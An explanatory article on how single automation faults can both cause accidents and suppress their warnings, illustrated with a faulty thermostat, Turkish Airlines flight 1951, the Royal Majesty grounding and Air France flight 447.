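# How faults in automation cause accidents and hide the warnings, and why operators miss them

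## What does it mean for a fault to start an accident and hide the warning?

Automation is machinery that measures a condition, compares it with a target and acts to close the gap, usually with a person watching over it. Examples include autopilots, thermostats, cruise controls and power station controllers. The person can often notice a fault because a light comes on, a needle drifts out of its normal range or something smells of burning. A smaller group of faults is harder to notice because these faults both push the system towards harm and remove or falsify the signs that would have warned the person. Much of the evidence about them comes from airliners, because investigators reconstruct airliner accidents in great detail.

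Sherry and Mauro (2015), who research cockpit automation, wrote in *Mitigating functional complexity failures* that such failures "start a fire and simultaneously turn off the fire alarm". The analogy may be older than their paper, since they put it in quotation marks.

The fire stands for the hazard. In an aircraft, this is typically a wrong command from the automation to the engines or control surfaces, and the aircraft's response, such as a steady loss of speed. The fire alarm stands for everything that could have alerted the crew in time, including warning lights, horns, and ordinary speed readings that weren't designed as warnings. The alarm is "off" if it stays silent, and effectively off if it sounds too late or if a false but reassuring reading takes its place. "Simultaneously" is the most important word because it means that one fault both creates the hazard and disables the warning,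 so the accident doesn't require a second failure.

When a fault starts an accident and hides the warning, nobody intended it to. Sherry and Mauro treat automation as if it had intentions, but only in a thought experiment meant to find weak points in a design. In it, the crew and the automation are opponents, each trying to observe, orient, decide and act faster than the other, and deception and distraction are among the automation's techniques.

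### A thermostat with a bad sensor

Suppose a thermostat is set to 21 °C, and its temperature sensor slowly drifts until it reads 6 degrees too low. The thermostat runs the heater until the sensor reads 21, when the air is actually at 27. The wall display uses the same sensor, so it also shows 21. If an alarm set to sound at 26 uses that sensor too, it will stay silent, because the sensor won't read 26 until the air reaches 32, and the heater shuts off at 27.

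In general, if the sensor reads *b* degrees too low and the target is *T*, the room settles at *T* + *b* while the display shows *T*, so the display doesn't reveal the error. Better control doesn't help, since it only holds the display closer to *T*. A sensor stuck at 20 would be worse, because the heater would never shut off and the display would look normal the whole time.

Someone sitting in the room would feel hot whatever the bad sensor reads, but someone supervising forty rooms from a screen in another building has only the readings. Pilots are somewhere between the two. They can hear the engines and feel the aircraft tilt, but they cannot sense airspeed directly, and at night or in cloud they depend heavily on instruments.

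### Coincidence and common cause

The same thermostat can help to separate three situations that people easily run together.

In one case, the heater's switch jams on while the sensor stays healthy. The display climbs and the alarm sounds at 26, whether or not anyone responds. In another, the switch jams on a month after the alarm's battery died, so the alarm is silent because of an unrelated failure. The drifting sensor differs because it causes both the overheating and the alarm's silence. This is a shared-cause fault, and the fire alarm analogy applies only to this case.

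You can quickly tell a common cause from a coincidence by checking whether one repair would fix both the accident and the missing warning. Replacing the drifting sensor stops the overheating and restores the alarm, but freeing the jammed switch still leaves the house with a dead alarm.

Aircraft engineers make the same distinctions. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), guides manufacturers on showing that their systems are safe. It defines a latent failure as one that nobody detects and no indicator shows when it occurs. The dead battery is an example. Redundancy means having more than one *independent* way of doing a job. A "single failure" includes any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent of each other, for instance because they have a common cause. By this definition, the overheated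 room and the silent alarm are a single failure.

The FAA tells designers to assume that any single component may fail on any flight, however unlikely, and to make sure that no such failure is catastrophic. The techniques it lists include indicators that alert the crew to detected failures, and procedures for the crew to follow once they have detected one. Both work only after a person or a system has detected the failure. A shared-cause fault can disable both at once, and it also undermines any calculation that multiplies the chance of the hazard by the chance of a failed alarm as if the two were independent.

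Here, "fault" includes cases in which nothing is broken. Sherry and Mauro were writing about what they call functional complexity failures, in which every component works as specified but the automation still issues the wrong command in rare circumstances.

### Supervising a machine that is usually right

The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit organisation, observes that pilots have become more like monitors or supervisors as automation has improved. They increasingly look at a solution the computer has worked out and either let it continue or stop it.

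Under the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which advises airlines on procedures and training, pilots are still responsible for the flightpath at all times, whatever the automation is doing. Each pilot should know the aircraft's actual and intended paths and be able to fly from one to the other by hand. One pilot controls the aircraft, and the other should always be ready to step in. Guidance from ICAO (2022), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, includes a drill in which the pilot flying confirms each entry into the flight computer with the other pilot, activates it, monitors what the automation does, and intervenes if necessary.

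Monitoring is the difficult part. When airlines first introduced automated flight controls, the researcher Earl Wiener observed crews at work and found that they wanted answers to four questions: What is the automation doing now? Why is it doing that? How did it get into this state? What will it do next? Barshi, Degani and colleagues repeat these questions in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* because pilots still ask them. When the answer differs from what the crew expected, researchers call this an automation surprise.

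To answer those questions, a pilot needs a mental model, meaning an understanding of what the automation senses, what it controls and what it will do next. Mauro explains in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* that the pilot must also keep updating this model with current information. That requires knowing where to look, actually looking, interpreting the reading correctly and fitting it together with the other information. All of these steps depend on the reading being present and true. Even a pilot who understood the thermostat above perfectly would still see its false reading of 21.

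### Cues and alerts

A supervisor relies on two sorts of signs, alerts and cues. The NASA study *Alerts and Cues on the Flight Deck* (Berman, Kochan and colleagues, 2017) describes what the pilots of five airliner types would see, hear, feel or smell in 23 versions of ten abnormal events, from engine fires to stalls. It defines an alert as a signal that the manufacturer designed to capture attention and report a specific condition, such as a light, message, sound or vibration. It uses "cue" only for signals that carry information without being designed as alerts, like the smell of smoke or a pressure gauge resting at an odd value. It is more convenient to use "cue" for anything an operator could perceive that shows the state of the system, which makes an alert an especially noticeable kind of cue.

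An ordinary reading is useful only if someone is looking at it. An alert interrupts a person who is looking elsewhere, but it depends on data to trigger it. Alerting systems also withhold some alerts deliberately. Berman and colleagues distinguish *inhibition*, where the system holds back a valid alert because it would distract the crew (such as a minor air-conditioning caution as the aircraft accelerates for takeoff), from *suppression*, where the system cancels an alert because its logic classifies the underlying data as unreliable. Both features are sensible, but suppression also means that a bad sensor can silence a warning. If the dangerous condition is real and an alert that should appear does not, the result is a false negative.

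Masking occurs when the automation, or the fault that drives it, removes, delays or disguises a cue that would otherwise have been there. Some hazards have no signs at first, so there is no cue to mask. One of the events in the NASA study, for example, is a fire hidden behind the cabin walls, which produces no alerts or other cues in its early stages.

### The aircraft systems involved

The autopilot points the aircraft by moving the control surfaces, the hinged panels on the wings and tail, and the autothrottle sets engine power. On many approaches to landing, the autopilot keeps the aircraft on the glide path, the sloping line down to the runway, while the autothrottle maintains its speed. Dekker, in a 2009 human factors report for the Dutch Safety Board, points out that the autopilot will therefore hold the nose wherever the glide path requires and will not lower it to regain lost speed.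 If the autothrottle stops maintaining speed, as it did on Turkish Airlines flight 1951, the aircraft can stay on the glide path while it slows down.

Both devices operate in modes, which are settings that fix what the automation controls and which target it pursues. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe write in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises* that a pilot should know four things about each mode: what it controls (pitch or thrust, for example), which data it uses, what target it is pursuing, and what happens when it reaches or misses that target.

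In one of their examples, an aircraft is climbing to an assigned altitude. Near that altitude, the automation switches itself into a mode for capturing it. At that moment air traffic control assigns a lower altitude, and the pilot dials it in. The automation is no longer responding to new entries, so the aircraft doesn't level off at either altitude and keeps climbing. This happens without any equipment failing, and it would not happen to a pilot flying by hand.

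Much of an automated flight system consists of choices of this sort. Sherry, Baldo and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Design Error Archetypes in the Development of Explainable-Machine Learning (X-ML) Systems*, divide such a system into three steps. It interprets its inputs, of which there may be more than a hundred, then chooses modes and targets, and then calculates the commands for the engines and control surfaces. They attribute over 80% of the system's functional behaviour to the choice of modes and targets. A false input can therefore put the automation into a mode meant for another part of the flight, not just make a command slightly wrong.

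Pilots can read the current modes on the flight mode annunciator, a strip at the top of each pilot's main display. In the altitude example, a short code for the capture mode would flash there. The strip is an important cue but not a very effective one. In the FAA's *ACT ARC Recommendation 15-11*, an advisory committee on airline training concluded from incident reports, cockpit observations and flight data that pilots lacked understanding and awareness of the modes the strip displays. The strip also shows only the mode, not whether the data behind it are correct.

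Two sensors come up repeatedly in accidents of this kind. A radio altimeter measures height above the ground by sending a radio signal down and timing the echo. A barometric altimeter calculates altitude from air pressure. Near the ground, an airliner therefore has two largely separate ways of measuring its height, but the automation doesn't necessarily compare the two readings.

The other sensor measures angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Up to a point, a larger angle gives more lift. Past a critical angle, the airflow separates from the wing and lift drops, which is called a stall. Dave Carbaugh, a chief pilot at Boeing, told the Flight Safety Foundation that crews naturally react by continuing to pull back on the controls, which makes a stall worse. Losing speed can also lead to a stall. A slower wing produces less lift, so an aircraft that slows down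 while holding its path has to keep raising its nose, which increases the angle of attack.

The stick shaker warns pilots of an approaching stall by rattling the control column. Barshi and colleagues note that it rarely activates in normal operations, and then only briefly. It also relies on the angle-of-attack sensor, so a faulty sensor can set it off when no stall is near.

### Nineteen stalls

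*Controlled Flight into Stall (CFIS)* (Sherry and Mauro, 2014) analysed nineteen airliner accidents in which a structurally and mechanically sound aircraft slowed down until it stalled. Each aircraft had dropped below the usual minimum speed of 1.3 times its stall speed, which is 130 knots for an aircraft that stalls at 100. A companion paper, *Design of Cockpit displays to explicitly support flight crew intervention tasks* (Sherry and Mauro, 2014), describes the sequence. A trigger such as a sensor failure or a crew entry changes the automation's mode, the new mode produces an inappropriate command, and the command takes the aircraft below its safe speed. The triggers, mode changes and commands varied between accidents, and no single intervention would have worked for all of them.

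In each case the crew was the last safeguard. According to Sherry and Mauro, the automation met a reliability standard of 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 100,000, in situations that called for 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. If failures occur at the first rate and accidents are allowed only at the second, the crew can miss no more than one failure in 10,000. That would be hard even with a clear alert every time. Sherry and Mauro later wrote in *Functional Complexity Failures and Automation Surprises* (2015) that in these nineteen accidents the flight deck lacked both the relevant information and noticeable cues.

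However, the analogy probably doesn't fit all nineteen strictly. In one subgroup, the automation had stopped steering towards the target speed, either because it was no longer connected to the controls or because it had entered a mode designed to ignore that target, such as the one for raising the nose just before touchdown. The displays had not been designed to indicate this explicitly, so there was no alarm for the fault to turn off. Low-speed alerts did not fill the gap because they come only after the speed is already too low.

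A missing indicator and a masked one may look the same to pilots, but they are separate design problems. Adding an indicator can solve the first. It won't solve the second if the new indicator takes its data from the faulty sensor, because it will display the same error.

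## How did one faulty altimeter slow an airliner and remove its speed protection?

Turkish Airlines flight 1951 had both a missing indicator and a masked one. On 25 February 2009, the Boeing 737-800 was flying from Istanbul to Amsterdam's Schiphol airport with 128 passengers and seven crew members when it stalled on final approach and fell into a field 1.5 kilometres short of the runway. The fullest account is the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), which draws on the flight data and voice recorders. In *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, Dekker (2009) examined what the pilots could have known during the approach.

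Three pilots were in the cockpit. The captain, on the left, was also an instructor and had almost 11,000 hours on the 737. The first officer, on the right, was flying. He had about 4,000 hours from the air force, but this was only his 17th supervised flight with passengers. A third pilot sat behind them to point out anything they missed.

### A height of minus eight feet

The aircraft had two radio altimeters, one for each side of the cockpit. The left one began to give wrong heights soon after takeoff. During the descent, the captain's display showed −8 feet at times, while the first officer's display was correct. These altimeters read zero when the main wheels touch the runway, and between −2 and −6 feet once the nose wheel is also down. A height of −8 feet is therefore impossible, but it is within the range the equipment can transmit.

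Each altimeter labels every height it sends. "Normal" means other systems may use the height. "Fail warn" means the altimeter has detected a fault in itself. A red flag then appears on the pilot's display, and the autothrottle switches to the right-hand altimeter. On flight 1951, no flag appeared and the autothrottle didn't switch. The flight recorder doesn't store the labels, so the Dutch Safety Board had the same type of autothrottle tested on the ground. It reacted as it had in the accident only when the false heights were labelled "normal".

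Both safeguards therefore depended on the faulty altimeter to report its own fault. The altimeter's computer passed its self-test even after the crash. The investigators never found a single cause for the false reading, but they reproduced it once by reducing the insulation between the antennas until the signal went from transmitter to receiver without reaching the ground. The altimeter then read −8 feet, with the label "normal".

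### Idle thrust, and nothing to restore the speed

The autothrottle has a mode called "retard flare" for the last moments of a landing. It closes the throttles while the nose comes up for touchdown. The mode engages when four conditions hold together:

- the radio height is below 27 feet
- the flaps, the panels that extend from the wing for slow flight, are out by more than 12.5 degrees
- the autothrottle is in a mode that controls speed
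- the autopilot is neither capturing a selected altitude nor holding one.

The false height met the first condition while the aircraft was still at 2,000 feet. The crew extended the flaps far enough at 10:23:50 local time. From then on, only the autopilot's altitude hold kept retard flare from engaging. At 10:24:13, by Dekker's timing, the crew selected a descent at a fixed rate, which they needed to do to reach the runway. That ended the altitude hold, and one second later the autothrottle went into retard flare and closed the throttles.

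In this mode the autothrottle no longer tries to hold the speed the crew selected. Dekker notes that it also stops providing envelope protection, which automatically keeps an aircraft within safe limits of speed, pitch and bank. If a pilot pushes the thrust levers forward and lets go, the autothrottle pulls them back. This suits an aircraft a few feet above the runway that needs to slow down. At 2,000 feet, one false altitude reading had both cut the thrust and disabled the function that would have restored it. The mode would end only if a pilot disconnected the autothrottle or pressed the go-around button, which commands a climb away from the runway, or if the left altimeter recovered or signaled a failure.

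Meanwhile the right-hand autopilot, which was getting the correct height from the right-hand altimeter, kept raising the nose to stay on the glide path. At a fixed angle of attack, lift is proportional to the square of the airspeed. The target landing speed was 144 knots, but the aircraft eventually slowed to 107, where the same angle would have given only (107/144)² ≈ 0.55 of the lift. The autopilot made up the difference, a factor of about 1.8, by increasing the angle, so a pilot who checked only the glide path would have seen nothing wrong.

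### Why the right-hand autopilot did not isolate the fault

The crew knew something was wrong with a radio altimeter. The captain said "radio altimeter" at 10:16:52, after a false warning about the landing gear. At 10:24:36, 22 seconds after the throttles had closed, the third pilot said they had a radio altimeter failure, and the captain replied "okay".

According to Dekker, that answer was reasonable given what 737 pilots had learned. Their manual described two independent altimeters serving two flight control computers, one on each side. Their training course taught that the autothrottle took its commands from the flight control computer. With the right-hand autopilot and computer in charge, a pilot would conclude that a fault on the left didn't matter. But the autothrottle took its height from the left altimeter whichever autopilot was flying, unless that altimeter signalled that it had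 failed. The Dutch Safety Board describes this as a holdover from the original 737 design, which gave priority to the captain's side. It found no mention of the link in any 737 manual or training document for pilots.

Dekker suggests that the crew may have set up the cockpit this way to keep the bad altimeter out of the approach, but nothing on the voice recording confirms it. Turkish Airlines crews normally used the right-hand autopilot anyway when the first officer was flying. Either way, the crew would have had no reason to distrust the autothrottle, given how they understood the system.

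The airline's usual practice was to engage both autopilots for this type of approach, and the first officer tried to do so just before 10:23. He pressed the button too early in the sequence, so the system began switching from the right autopilot to the left instead of adding the left one. The left autopilot did not engage because its computer had stored the height of −8 feet. For a few seconds, neither autopilot was flying the aircraft. The crew re-engaged the right one and did not try to engage both again.

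This may have deprived them of a warning. When both autopilots are on and the two altimeters disagree, both autopilots can disconnect, which sounds a horn. This had happened on the same aircraft two days earlier, on an approach to London Heathrow. The left altimeter gave a negative height, the autopilots disconnected at 500 feet and the throttles closed. After four seconds the crew disconnected the autothrottle, and they landed safely.

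From 2006, new 737s came with autothrottle software that compared the two altimeters' readings and was meant to block retard flare if they differed by more than 20 feet. About 1,200 older aircraft, including this one, had an autothrottle from another manufacturer that could not run the software. The Dutch Safety Board's tests showed that the newer software did not prevent every false activation.

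### An approach that called for idle thrust

An aircraft normally flies level until it meets the glide path from below. Flight 1951 met it from above because air traffic control kept it at 2,000 feet and turned it towards the runway so late that it lined up 5.5 nautical miles out, about 170 feet above the path. It needed to line up at least 6.2 miles out to meet the path from below at that altitude. More than half of the approaches to this runway involved such a short turn. The controllers' rules required them to offer the short turn to the crew and clear the aircraft to a lower altitude, but on this flight they did neither.

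The crew now had to descend steeply and slow down at the same time, which required idle thrust. They set a descent rate of 1,400 feet per minute. With the throttles closed, the speed dipped to 158 knots, then rose to 169 by the time the aircraft reached the glide path at 10:24:46, at about 1,300 feet. That was 9 knots above the selected speed of 160. At 10:25:10 the crew extended the flaps fully and selected 144 knots, so the aircraft had to slow further.

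According to the Dutch Safety Board, the aircraft did what the crew wanted for about 75 seconds (Dekker says 70). The thrust should then have increased again, but the levers stayed where they were and the speed kept falling as before. To notice the fault at that point, the crew had to notice that a change had not happened, which Dekker calls a non-event.

In a commentary in Aviation Week, a pilot argues that pilots should keep a hand on the throttles throughout an approach and check whether the levers are moving as they want. One of the similar incidents in the Dutch report supports this. At Calgary in July 2009, a first officer felt the levers move back at about 150 feet, disconnected the autothrottle and landed safely. The technique would have helped less on flight 1951, because the levers moved back once, when the crew wanted them to, and a hand on them would have felt nothing after that.

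### What the crew could see, hear and feel

The table below lists the cues in order of time. "Disguised" means that the cue looked like normal operation.

| Local time | Cue | Absent, disguised or visible? |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | Red flag for a failed altimeter | Absent. The altimeter labelled its false heights "normal". |
| At times during the descent and approach | −8 feet on the captain's display | Visible, on the left side only. |
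| 10:15:06 to 10:19:01 | Landing gear horn, three times, first above 8,000 feet | Audible, but it pointed to the wheels. The manual did not say that a bad altimeter could trigger it. |
| 10:22:58 | Second autopilot fails to engage and a horn sounds for four seconds | Visible and audible. The crew did not discuss the reason. |
| 10:23:43 | Landing gear horn for five seconds | Audible, but easy to take as normal. The wheels were still up, and the crew lowered them straight afterwards. |
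| Shortly after 10:24:09 and 10:24:46 | The two bars that show how to steer vanish from the captain's display, one after the other | Visible. Nobody remarked on it. |
| 10:24:14 | Flight mode annunciator changes to "RETARD" | Disguised. The same word marks a normal descent mode. |
| 10:24:14 | Thrust levers move to idle | Disguised. The crew wanted idle thrust. |
| From 10:25:10 | Thrust levers stay at idle after the final flap setting | Disguised. Nothing moved. |
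| Between 10:25:10 and 10:25:27 | Green "armed" and amber "do not arm" lights for the speed brakes come on together | Visible, but they pointed to the speed brakes. |
| 10:25:23 | Speed falls below 144 knots | Visible on the speed scale, along with an arrow showing the trend. |
| 10:25:23 to 10:25:47 | Audible low-speed alert | Absent. The aircraft did not have one. |
| From about 10:25:32 | Nose rises from 5 degrees towards 10 | Visible on the artificial horizon. |
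| 10:25:38 | Box around the speed turns amber and flashes, at about 126 knots | Visible, but silent. |
| 10:25:47 | Stick shaker | Felt and heard. |

Several of these signs came from the faulty altimeter, but they drew attention to the wheels, the autopilots or the speed brakes. The Dutch Safety Board concluded that only one indication, the word "RETARD", referred to the autothrottle's wrong mode.

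The word was a poor clue because, as Dekker explains, the 737 displays it for two modes without distinguishing them. In the descent version, the throttles close and the autothrottle then normally moves into another mode, which still protects the speed and lets a pilot push the levers forward. In the landing version, the autothrottle neither protects the speed nor lets the pilot push the levers forward. About five minutes earlier, the first officer had chosen a different kind of descent, and the autothrottle had correctly entered the descent version. When the word appeared again, the display should have read "MCP SPD", the code for holding the selected speed. Dekker doubts that a pilot on his 17th flight would have readily remembered that detail.

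With a working altimeter, flight 1951 would have kept both its thrust and its speed protection, so this was a shared-cause fault. The masking was partly bad luck, because the steep approach that made idle thrust look right had nothing to do with the altimeter. The speed display, artificial horizon and stick shaker don't depend on radio height and all worked, so the crew still had accurate cues at the end and some time to act on them.

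### Twenty-four seconds

According to the Dutch Safety Board, the speed fell below the selected 144 knots at 10:25:23, at about 750 feet. The stick shaker started at 10:25:47, at about 460 feet and roughly 109 knots.

- Time available: 10:25:47 − 10:25:23 = **24 seconds**
- Height lost: 750 − 460 = 290 feet, or about 12 feet per second
- Speed lost: 144 − 109 = 35 knots, or about 1.5 knots per second

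Dekker puts the stick shaker one second later and the start of the shortfall at about 10:25:20. The interval between them is 28 seconds, which he rounds to thirty.

In the first few of the 24 seconds, the aircraft was only a few knots slow, too little to cause alarm. The amber box began to flash with nine seconds left. The crew spent almost the whole period on the landing checklist, which they had started late because catching the glide path had given them extra work. They checked the speed brakes, wheels, flaps and lights, and the third pilot told the cabin crew to sit down. At 10:25:37 the captain called out "five hundred", a height he could have read from the right side of his display, while the speed, about 125 knots, was at the same eye level on the left.

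The same aircraft had a very similar failure the day before. Approaching Damascus with only the right-hand autopilot engaged, it went into retard flare at about 2,500 feet and stayed in that mode for 94 seconds. On flight 1951, the stick shaker activated 93 seconds after the mode change. On the Damascus approach, the speed fell 16 knots below the selected value before the throttles moved forward. The aircraft was then at about 1,400 feet, so the crew had much more room to recover than the crew of flight 1951. They landed safely and did not record the problem in the aircraft's log.

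### The attempt to recover

When the stick shaker started, someone pushed the control column and thrust levers forward within about a second. The Dutch Safety Board believes it was the first officer, based on the recorded control movements. The captain then said "I have" and took over when the levers were about halfway forward. The first officer probably let go. The autothrottle, still in its landing mode, pulled the levers back to idle in about a second.

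One of the pilots disconnected the autothrottle at 10:25:50, but the levers stayed at idle until 10:25:56, nine seconds after the stick shaker started. (In Dekker's earlier report, full power was selected at 10:25:51.) The engines then needed almost four seconds to reach full thrust. The autopilot had kept raising the nose during the warning, and the aircraft had stalled about five seconds into it. At between 400 and 450 feet above the ground, it was too low to recover, because a stalled 737-800 needs 500 to 800 feet.

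Simulator tests at Boeing showed that the crew could have saved the aircraft with normal technique if they had applied full thrust within about five seconds of the stick shaker activating. In a further simulation, a pilot who disconnected the autopilot at once and held the nose just below the stalling angle could wait nine seconds before applying thrust and still recover. The aircraft lost about 450 feet in that recovery, nearly all the height that flight 1951 had.

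The first officer's first movements were correct, although the Flight Safety Foundation's description of the pilots' reactions as "uncoordinated and incorrect" is fair for the crew as a whole. He had qualified on the 737 two months earlier, on a course that included stall practice. The captain had qualified about thirteen years earlier, and the rules did not require him to practise stalls again. The written procedure included advancing the thrust levers fully, but not disconnecting the autothrottle first.

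Nine people died: the three pilots, one member of the cabin crew and five passengers. Another 120 were injured, and six passengers escaped unhurt.

### What the investigators concluded

The Dutch Safety Board found fault with both the design and the crew's actions. Airlines had been reporting trouble with these altimeters for years. Recorded data from the accident aircraft showed wrong heights 148 times in its last 1,143 flights, and pilots had reported only a small share of them. In 2004 a Boeing safety panel discussed two flights on which retard flare had engaged at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. Boeing decided this was not a safety problem, partly because it considered the event very unlikely at low height and partly because it expected the cockpit indications to alert pilots in time. The Board thought Boeing could have recognised the danger and should have told pilots about it. It recommended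 a more reliable altimeter, a correction to the autothrottle's response and a study of an audible low-speed warning.

The crew should have abandoned the landing at 1,000 feet. The airline's rules for approaches in cloud required the final flap setting, suitable engine thrust and a finished checklist by that height, and flight 1951 had none of these. Pressing the go-around button would also have ended retard flare, so following the rule could have saved the aircraft even if nobody had worked out what was wrong. The investigators also found that the pilots failed to monitor speed and pitch and did not carry out the stall recovery correctly.

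They did not expect the crew to have understood the fault, since nothing in the pilots' documents connected the left altimeter to the autothrottle. Dekker went further and argued that advice to watch the automation more closely does not fix the real weakness, because a single failure can still produce the same sequence.

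## How can one fault both cause the harm and silence the warning?

The faulty altimeter on flight 1951 reported a height at which the designers had deliberately switched off the autothrottle's speed protection, so the protection was inactive even though it was undamaged. Other machines lose their warnings in different ways, depending on how designers connect the sensors, controls and alarms. In the simplest arrangement, the controls, display and alarm all use the same data. This arrangement was part of the reason a cruise ship ran aground in 1995.

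### One source for the steering, the map and the alarm

The *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. At 22:25 the next evening it ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers thought they were in the shipping lanes, about 17 miles away. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. In *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the error to a loose cable.

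The cable connected the ship's GPS receiver to its antenna. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable had separated enough for the receiver to lose the satellites, and within another 20 minutes the loss was permanent. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which calculates a position from the last known one and the ship's speed and heading since then. It took the heading from the gyrocompass and the speed from the speed log, but did not account for wind and current pushing the ship off its track.

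The autopilot was supposed to make that allowance by comparing the reported position with a programmed track and steering back whenever the ship strayed. But the dead-reckoned position didn't include the drift, so the autopilot detected no error to correct. Wind and waves from the east-northeast pushed the ship west-southwest for about 33 hours, at an average of half a knot, while the map on the radar screen showed it on its track.

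The autopilot did have an alarm for bad position data. It made its own dead-reckoning estimate, *E*, and compared it with the position from the GPS receiver, *G*. The rule was to sound the alarm if *G* and *E* were more than 200 metres apart. The signal paths show why it stayed silent:

- With satellites, *G* comes from the satellites and *E* from the gyrocompass and speed log, so the two can disagree.
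- Without satellites, *G* and *E* both come from the gyrocompass and speed log, so they agree wherever the ship is.

Another alarm compared the reported position with the planned track, but it couldn't sound either, because the autopilot was steering to keep the reported position on that track. The officers also marked the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart matched the screen.

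Two companies had made incompatible assumptions. Raytheon, which made the receiver, programmed it to mark dead-reckoned positions as invalid and assumed that other equipment would read the mark. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, didn't program it to check for this. Its designers expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blank positions, stop sending, or repeat the same position, all of which the autopilot could detect. Instead, the receiver sent a smooth series of plausible positions, labelled with the code for a GPS device. The NTSB found that the industry's data standard had no proper code for a GPS receiver using dead reckoning, but also that STN Atlas should have used the invalid mark. The *Royal Majesty*'s receiver had marked its data correctly, unlike the altimeter on flight 1951, which labelled false data as good.

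The GPS had sometimes become unreliable for a few minutes at a time. When it did, the map jumped about and the position alarm usually sounded. The officers therefore had reason to think that bad GPS data would always set off the alarm, but a lasting fault did not.

Some warnings didn't depend on the shared data, but they were weak. The receiver chirped for one second when it lost the satellites and then showed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters. It was in the chart room, behind the main console, and the installer hadn't connected its external alarm. A depth alarm could have sounded perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was set to 0 metres, the harbour setting, instead of the usual 3. The wrong depth setting was a coincidence, like the thermostat alarm's dead battery, because reconnecting the GPS cable would not have corrected it.

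The ship also had a working Loran-C receiver, which calculates a position from radio stations on land. Near Bermuda, the Loran-C and GPS positions could normally differ by up to a mile, so a comparison would have needed a wide tolerance. But at half a knot of drift, the difference would have exceeded even a two-mile tolerance after about four hours, with more than a day left to correct the course. The autopilot could not compare the two receivers, and the NTSB concluded that the officers were not making deliberate comparisons either.

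The officers also missed accurate cues outside the window. The chief officer took a radar echo for the buoy at the entrance to the shipping lanes without confirming it by eye. The echo probably came from a different buoy, which marked a wreck. The second officer told the captain that he had seen the next buoy when he hadn't, and he did nothing when lookouts reported unexpected red lights and then blue and white water ahead. The NTSB listed his failure to act among the probable causes, along with the officers' overreliance on the automation, inadequate training and poor design. The loose cable disabled the automatic position checks, but the crew still had several chances to prevent the accident.

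### Protection that depends on the mode

Designers often enable a protection in some modes and disable it in others, because a speed or height that is dangerous in one part of a flight is normal in another. This creates a different path from a fault to a hidden hazard:

bad input → wrong mode → harmful command and no protection

On Flight 1951, a false height reading put the autothrottle into a landing mode that switched off its protection. The protection itself doesn't fail in such cases, so a technician who tests it afterwards will find it working. A second copy won't help if the same mode switches off both.

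A mode change can also remove a protection because the computers have classed the data it needs as unreliable. This happened on Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation agency, the BEA, describes both the crew's actions and the logic of the computers.

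When the pilot of an A330 moves the sidestick, computers calculate how far to move the control surfaces, using rules that Airbus calls control laws. Under normal law, the computers limit the angle of attack, so the aircraft can't stall even if a pilot holds the stick fully back. Under alternate law, they don't apply this limit, and holding the stick back can stall the aircraft.

The flight control computers receive three airspeed measurements and normally use the middle one. If one differs too much from the other two, the computers drop it and average the remaining two. If those two disagree, they reject both and switch to alternate law. They also switch if the airspeed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second.

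This works well against one bad sensor. But the A330's three airspeed probes, which are tubes facing into the airflow, all flew through the same ice crystals, which probably blocked them for about a minute. The autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected, and the computers switched to alternate law, as designed.

The crew got some notice of this. A loud alarm sounded when the autopilot disconnected, and within about ten seconds the pilot who wasn't flying had mentioned the lost speeds and alternate law. But no message stated that the computers had rejected the airspeeds; the messages reported only the consequences. The markings for the lowest safe speeds also disappeared from the speed scale.

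Alternate law also removed a physical cue. In a conventional aircraft, a pilot who holds altitude while losing speed has to pull the controls further and further back. If the thrust is too low, an A330 in alternate law can slow until it stalls without anyone touching the stick.

### A warning that needs a valid speed

Under alternate law, an audible stall warning takes the place of the lost protection. It depends on two conditions:

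sound the warning if the angle of attack is above the threshold **and** the angle-of-attack reading is valid

If the measured airspeed is below 60 knots on all three systems, the computers treat all the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, and the warning can't sound. The designers sensibly excluded these readings because the angle-of-attack sensors need enough airflow to work properly, and unreliable readings could cause false warnings.

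The accident began with ice in the probes, followed by the crew's inputs, and not with the warning logic. After the autopilot disconnected at 02:10:05, the pilot flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed steeply and lost speed. The other pilot told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb.

At 02:10:51 the stall warning began sounding continuously. The pilot flying applied full thrust but kept raising the nose, and the aircraft reached about 38,000 feet before it started to fall. The warning sounded for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. Other signals competed with it. A separate alert had sounded for 34 of the previous 46 seconds, and the bars that show a pilot how to steer had reappeared with a command to raise the nose slightly.

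The stall warning stopped just after the captain returned from a rest break. By then, the angle of attack was above 40 degrees and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the sea less than three minutes later.

The warning had stopped because the measured speeds were below 60 knots, although the aircraft was moving much faster. At the last recorded moment it was travelling forward at 107 knots and falling at about 108, a combined speed of roughly 150 knots, ignoring wind. The probes read low because air was reaching them from well below the nose instead of from straight ahead. The table shows how the warning responded.

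| Situation | Measured speed | Angle-of-attack reading | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall begins | Above 60 knots | Valid and too high | Sounds |
| Deep stall, nose held up | Below 60 knots | Invalid | Silent |
| Deep stall, nose lowered | Above 60 knots again | Valid and still too high | Sounds again |
| Recovery | Above 60 knots | Valid and safe | Silent |

Silence could therefore mean that the aircraft was safe or that it was in a very deep stall. Flight 447 never reached the condition in the last row. The crew needed to lower the nose, but the warning came back when they lowered it and stopped when they raised it. According to BEA, the pilot flying seems to have raised the nose in response to the returning warning at least twice.

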